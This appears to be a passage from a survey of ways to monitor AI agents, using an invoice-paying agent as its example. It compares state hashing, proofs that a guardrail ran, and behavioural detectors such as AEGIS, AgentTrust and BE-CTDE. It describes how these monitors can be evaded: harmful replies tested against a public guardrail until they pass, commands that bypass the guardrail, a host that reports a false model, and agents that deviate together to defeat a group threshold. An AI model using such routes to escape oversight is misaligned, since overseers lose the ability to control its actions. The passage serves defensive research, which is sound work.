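*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combines two verdicts on each action, one on whether someone had authorised it and one on whether the machine was in its approved state. Sokolov considers an authorised action on a machine that fails its check the most interesting case, because the agent's own log looks clean. In a small test with a software imitation of a security chip, the checks detected a swapped model measurement, an outdated proof and a forged outcome. The test did not vary the authorisation verdict.

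The table does the same for digests and behaviour, with one case from the invoice agent in each cell.

| | Usual behaviour | Unusual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Digest matches** | The approved instructions contain the mistaken €50,000 limit, and the agent pays €20,000 without asking, as it always has. Neither check raises an alarm. Response: let work continue, but regularly test the agent on invoices with known answers. | The agent tries to pay an invoice without looking for an order. Response: hold the payment for a person to review, and restore an earlier state if something has corrupted the current one. |
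| **Digest differs** | Someone has restored last week's supplier memory, so the next payment would go to an old account that criminals now control. Response: stop before the payment, find out what changed and restore the latest recorded state. | Someone has deleted the clerk's limit from the instructions, and the agent has begun paying large invoices without asking. Response: stop the agent, withdraw its bank credentials, save the evidence and try to recall the payments. |

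If the guard checks the state before every round, the agent never acts on altered instructions, so the case at the bottom right can arise only if the company checks less often or lets work continue after a mismatch.

A clerk's harmless correction to the supplier memory gives the same two results as the rollback, so a person has to look at what changed.

Nearly all honest payments fall in the top left cell, along with any harm that both checks miss. Random inspection finds such harm slowly. If one payment in 1,000 were wrong, a review of 100 random payments would have less than a 10% chance of including a wrong one.

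### Proving that a monitor ran

People who rely on a monitor may not run it themselves. A supplier, for example, might want assurance that the company screens its agent's replies. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use attestation to provide this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, actions or outputs. Theirs runs in a hardware-isolated environment. The environment computes a digest of the guardrail's code and configuration and signs it together with a digest of the request and the reply. The user checks the first digest against that of the published guardrail and the second against the messages exchanged.

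The developer's agent stays private because its instructions load after the measurement. The proof therefore covers the monitor but not the agent's state, the reverse of an ordinary state-hash check. A company could use the same method for an anomaly detector if it included the detector's baseline and threshold in the measured configuration.

In simulated tampering, verification detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 to the signed proof and all 100 to the agent's reply. The guardrail itself was much less reliable. On one set of messages, 41% of those it labelled unsafe were harmless, and it caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so a valid proof can accompany a harmful reply.

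Jin, Duan and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as evidence of safety. Users can verify the guardrail only because its code is public, but this also lets a dishonest developer test replies against it until harmful ones pass. The agent might also bypass the guardrail by running commands inside the protected environment, so they suggest letting the developer load only text that cannot run as code there.

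### Choosing a standard for behaviour

AEGIS compares an agent's actions with its assigned job, AgentTrust compares them with the agent's advertised abilities, and BE-CTDE compares them with a shared model's recommendations.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which monitors agents on the large shared computers that scientists use. An agent there may have permission to read several projects' data, so hidden instructions in one file could lead it to leak another project's data without breaking any access rule. AEGIS gives each job a profile that limits its files, network connections, tools, running time and data flows. The profile is signed and linked to the job number so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

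A monitor in the operating system records the agent's file access, network connections and program launches. Every second, it sends a signed bundle of this evidence to a verifier, which compares it with a baseline profile that people have approved and records the verdict in a hash chain. The profile usually doesn't have to be learned from past traces. The verifier also compares agents and raises an alarm if one writes to a location that another soon reads from.

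On a real computing node, AEGIS detected all four kinds of staged attack in three trials each. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds because each attack began halfway through the one-second interval between checks. Between 50 and 519 bytes typically left before detection, enough for a password or a bank account number. Checking every 100 milliseconds reduced the delay to 50 milliseconds but used about 11 times as much of the verifier's processing power, which was still less than half a percent.

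Li and colleagues then tested AEGIS in a simulation with one attack of each kind, removing in turn its limits on data volume, its rules for sensitive files, its comparison of agents and its list of known attack phrases. Each removal caused it to miss exactly one attack. A profile that contained only permitted file paths missed all four. Each rule therefore caught an attack that the others missed, but with only one attack per rule, the simulation cannot show how well the rules would handle variations.

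AEGIS raised no alarms on 42 harmless actions from six workflows, but with a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action. AEGIS also depends on an uncompromised operating system and a good profile. If the invoice agent's profile allowed payments to any account in the supplier memory, a payment to the thief's account would not break any rule.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, which tests whether agents keep to the abilities they advertise. It sends requests within those abilities, requests clearly outside them, and requests that only sound similar. A weather agent might be asked for today's weather in Paris, then to schedule a meeting, then how much snow Boston had last winter. A language model scores the wording of each answer, and the trace shows which tools the agent used. The baseline is the set of tools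 the agent uses for requests within its advertised abilities.

Reading both an agent's text and its trace can reveal a contradiction. If an agent politely refuses a request after using an undeclared tool, AgentTrust reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero. AgentTrust also gives zero to an answer about current weather if the agent used no tool, since the agent cannot have looked the weather up.

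Red Hat gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and AgentTrust examines behaviour only after the event. The test requests may never call for rarely used tools. The invoice agent consults the clerk on 2% of payments, so a random sample of 20 invoices has a 67% chance of including none that require *ask_clerk*. A proper question to the clerk could then look like a departure from the baseline. The language model that scores the answers may also share the agent's weaknesses.

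The BE-CTDE system uses a shared model's advice as the standard. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *BE-CTDE*, tested it on simulated robots crossing a grid, without language models. The system compares the square each robot entered with the square the shared model recommended. A robot that stays put when it should move one square has a deviation of 1 for that step. Its total over the sampled steps is *D*, and the system flags the robot if

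*D* > *μ* + *kσ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *D* across all the robots, and *k* was 1.5 in the tests.

This rule can miss robots when several have high totals at once, a weakness that affects any comparison within a small group. Suppose two of eight robots have a total of 8 and the others have 0. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 3.46 and the threshold is 7.2, so the rule flags both. If a third robot also has a total of 8, the mean rises to 3, the standard deviation to 3.87 and the threshold to 8.8, so the rule flags none. Huang and colleagues prove that among *n* robots the rule can never flag more than ⌈*n*/(1 + *k*²)⌉ − 1 at once, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

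With five invoice agents, the limit is one, so if two deviated equally, neither would be flagged. Lowering *k* to 1.2 would make it possible to flag both, but could also increase the number of honest agents flagged.

BE-CTDE records digests of the shared model and of the robots' behaviour on a blockchain. Huang and colleagues stress that a digest of the model identifies which version was in use but does not prove that this version produced a given action or that the reported position was true. They also say that a deviation measures inconsistency with the advice, not bad intent. An honest robot may deviate because its choices include some randomness or because something blocks its way.

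### What behavioural rules add to hashing

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) comes closest to reporting a measured gain. It describes a five-layer system for agents that work for different organisations. Identity and trust checks verify who is calling. An attestation check compares the model, an approved tool and a digest of the system prompt with approved versions. A policy layer then applies fixed rules to every tool call, and the last layer keeps a signed, hash-chained log.

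The tests used 14 attacks on agents that handle simulated student records, with five language models, five wordings and three repetitions. A panel of language models judged whether the system had stopped each attack. The system stopped 43% of attacks with no defence, 49% with identity checks, 61% with trust checks, 76% with attestation and 84% with the policy rules. Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the values in these totals from how the checks work. On the 11 attacks they tested at every stage, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

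The rows below show the attacks that changed most when attestation and then the policy rules were added.

| Attack | Before attestation | With attestation | With policy rules too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Replaced tool | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated transaction | 17% | 15% | 75% |
| Unauthorised change to another organisation's records | 13% | 16% | 71% |

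Attestation had no measurable effect on the last two attacks because the agent's setup was intact. The policy rules stopped most of them, but only when the agent made a call that a rule covered. For example, the rule against repeated transactions depended on a transaction number, which some models left out.

The swapped model, in contrast, did its work normally in every run. The ABCD framework would try to detect such a swap from signs like response time, but this experiment did not measure them. The attestation check also relies on the host, which could report the approved model while running another if it were compromised.

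The combined layers stopped instructions hidden in data in only 52% of trials, about the same as no defence. They also did little against a request that combined private data from two offices. A legitimate task can look the same, so the log flags such requests for review without blocking them.

These results show that rules about actions can stop attacks that a check of the agent's setup accepts. They do not show what anomaly detection would add, because someone had written the rules with known problems in mind. The other prototypes leave a similar gap:

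| Prototype | Tests against attacks | Closest comparison with hashing alone |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Staged attacks on one real computing node, and more in simulation | File-path rules alone against the full set of behavioural rules |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Staged attacks on real language models in a simulated group of organisations | Setup checks against setup checks plus rules for each action |
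| Proof-of-Guardrail | Tampering with the guardrail, proof and reply on a real cloud service | None |
| BE-CTDE | Disruptive robots, in simulation only | A ledger alone against a ledger with detection and financial penalties |
| AgentTrust | No published results | None |

In BE-CTDE's comparison, five of the eight robots misbehaved during training, but all behaved honestly in the test. On a grid without obstacles, robots collided in 49.7% of the steps with the ledger alone and 12.0% with the full system. When only three misbehaved, robots collided less with the ledger alone (2.5% against 7.4%), but robots that barely move also collide less. The comparison does not separate the effect of the detector from that of the penalties.

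*Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test that removed a behavioural layer from a larger system. The share of trials that met the behavioural guarantee fell from 100% to 0%, and every other combination of layers showed the same all-or-nothing dependence on the behavioural layer. A separate guarantee of atomicity, which usually means that a change happens completely or not at all, stayed at 100% when the layer was removed. This suggests that the layers do different jobs, but such a clear-cut result on artificial traces gives little idea of how well a detector would work in practice.

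A better experiment would run the same attacks and harmless tasks on one agent with neither check, with each check alone and with both. It could follow *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of security checks for agents' tools, which removes security mechanisms in 16 ways and repeats the full set of attacks and legitimate tasks each time. Sometimes a later check still stops an attack after an earlier one is removed. Adding layers in a fixed order, as in the tests of Agent Trust Infrastructure, can't reveal this overlap.

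### Delay, privacy and wrongful stops

Hash checks and fixed rules take little time compared with a call to a language model. Nguyen and Husain measured 174 microseconds per request, and harmless tasks succeeded about as often with their checks (92%) as without (91%).

In Proof-of-Guardrail's tests, isolated hardware made the agent and guardrail 25% to 38% slower, and each proof took another tenth of a second. The cloud server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one, or about $140 a month instead of $8. The extra expense might matter to a hobbyist but would hardly be noticeable to a company that pays thousands of invoices.

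Logs can expose private information, so Nguyen and Husain store only digests of the inputs to each tool call. An auditor can verify a value that someone supplies but cannot read it in the log. A behavioural detector for the invoice agent needs the actual amounts and accounts, so it would have to see them before they are hashed. Predictable values are also easy to guess from their digests. An outsider who knew the other inputs could hash every amount up to €100,000 in seconds, as there are only ten million possibilities. Adding a long secret random value before hashing prevents this.

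Even without any contents, the log shows which organisations work together and when. Rhodes and Kang, by contrast, keep copies of documents and tool results so that an auditor can replay a run. A compressed record of eight events takes about 1.1 kilobytes, but adding these copies can make it 10 to 100 times larger. The copies may also contain information the company wants to keep private. Proving that a run was valid without revealing its log remains an open problem in their design.

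Stopping an honest agent also does harm, which none of these studies measured in a working business. Suppose an alarm is correct with probability *p*, a bad payment costs *L* and a needless delay costs *c*. Holding the payment is cheaper on average when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If one in twelve of a detector's alarms is correct, holding a €5,000 payment is worthwhile when a needless delay costs less than about €455. If only 0.9% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier example with a million sessions, the limit falls to about €45. Delaying an invoice that is due in 30 days may cost nothing, but cutting off an agent that runs a hospital's appointments could cost far more.

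AEGIS matches its response to the severity of the violation. It can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials. A suspended job can resume after a false alarm, but ending a job may lose hours of work.

Penalties that accumulate can be harsher. In BE-CTDE, a flagged robot loses a deposit of one token, while an unflagged robot gains a tenth of a token plus, in some versions, a share of the lost deposits. Without that share, an honest robot loses tokens on average if the detector wrongly flags it in more than about 9% of rounds. A robot whose balance falls below a minimum permanently loses its influence on training. Disruptive robots that escape detection also receive the rewards.

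If the guard halts all work after any mismatch, an attacker could stop payments by changing one character in the supplier memory. The company therefore needs a quick way to inspect the change and restore the recorded state.

How the agent resumes work matters as much as how it stops. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested a robot control system with and without its recovery component. The robots recovered in 93.0% of cases with it and 31.1% without it.
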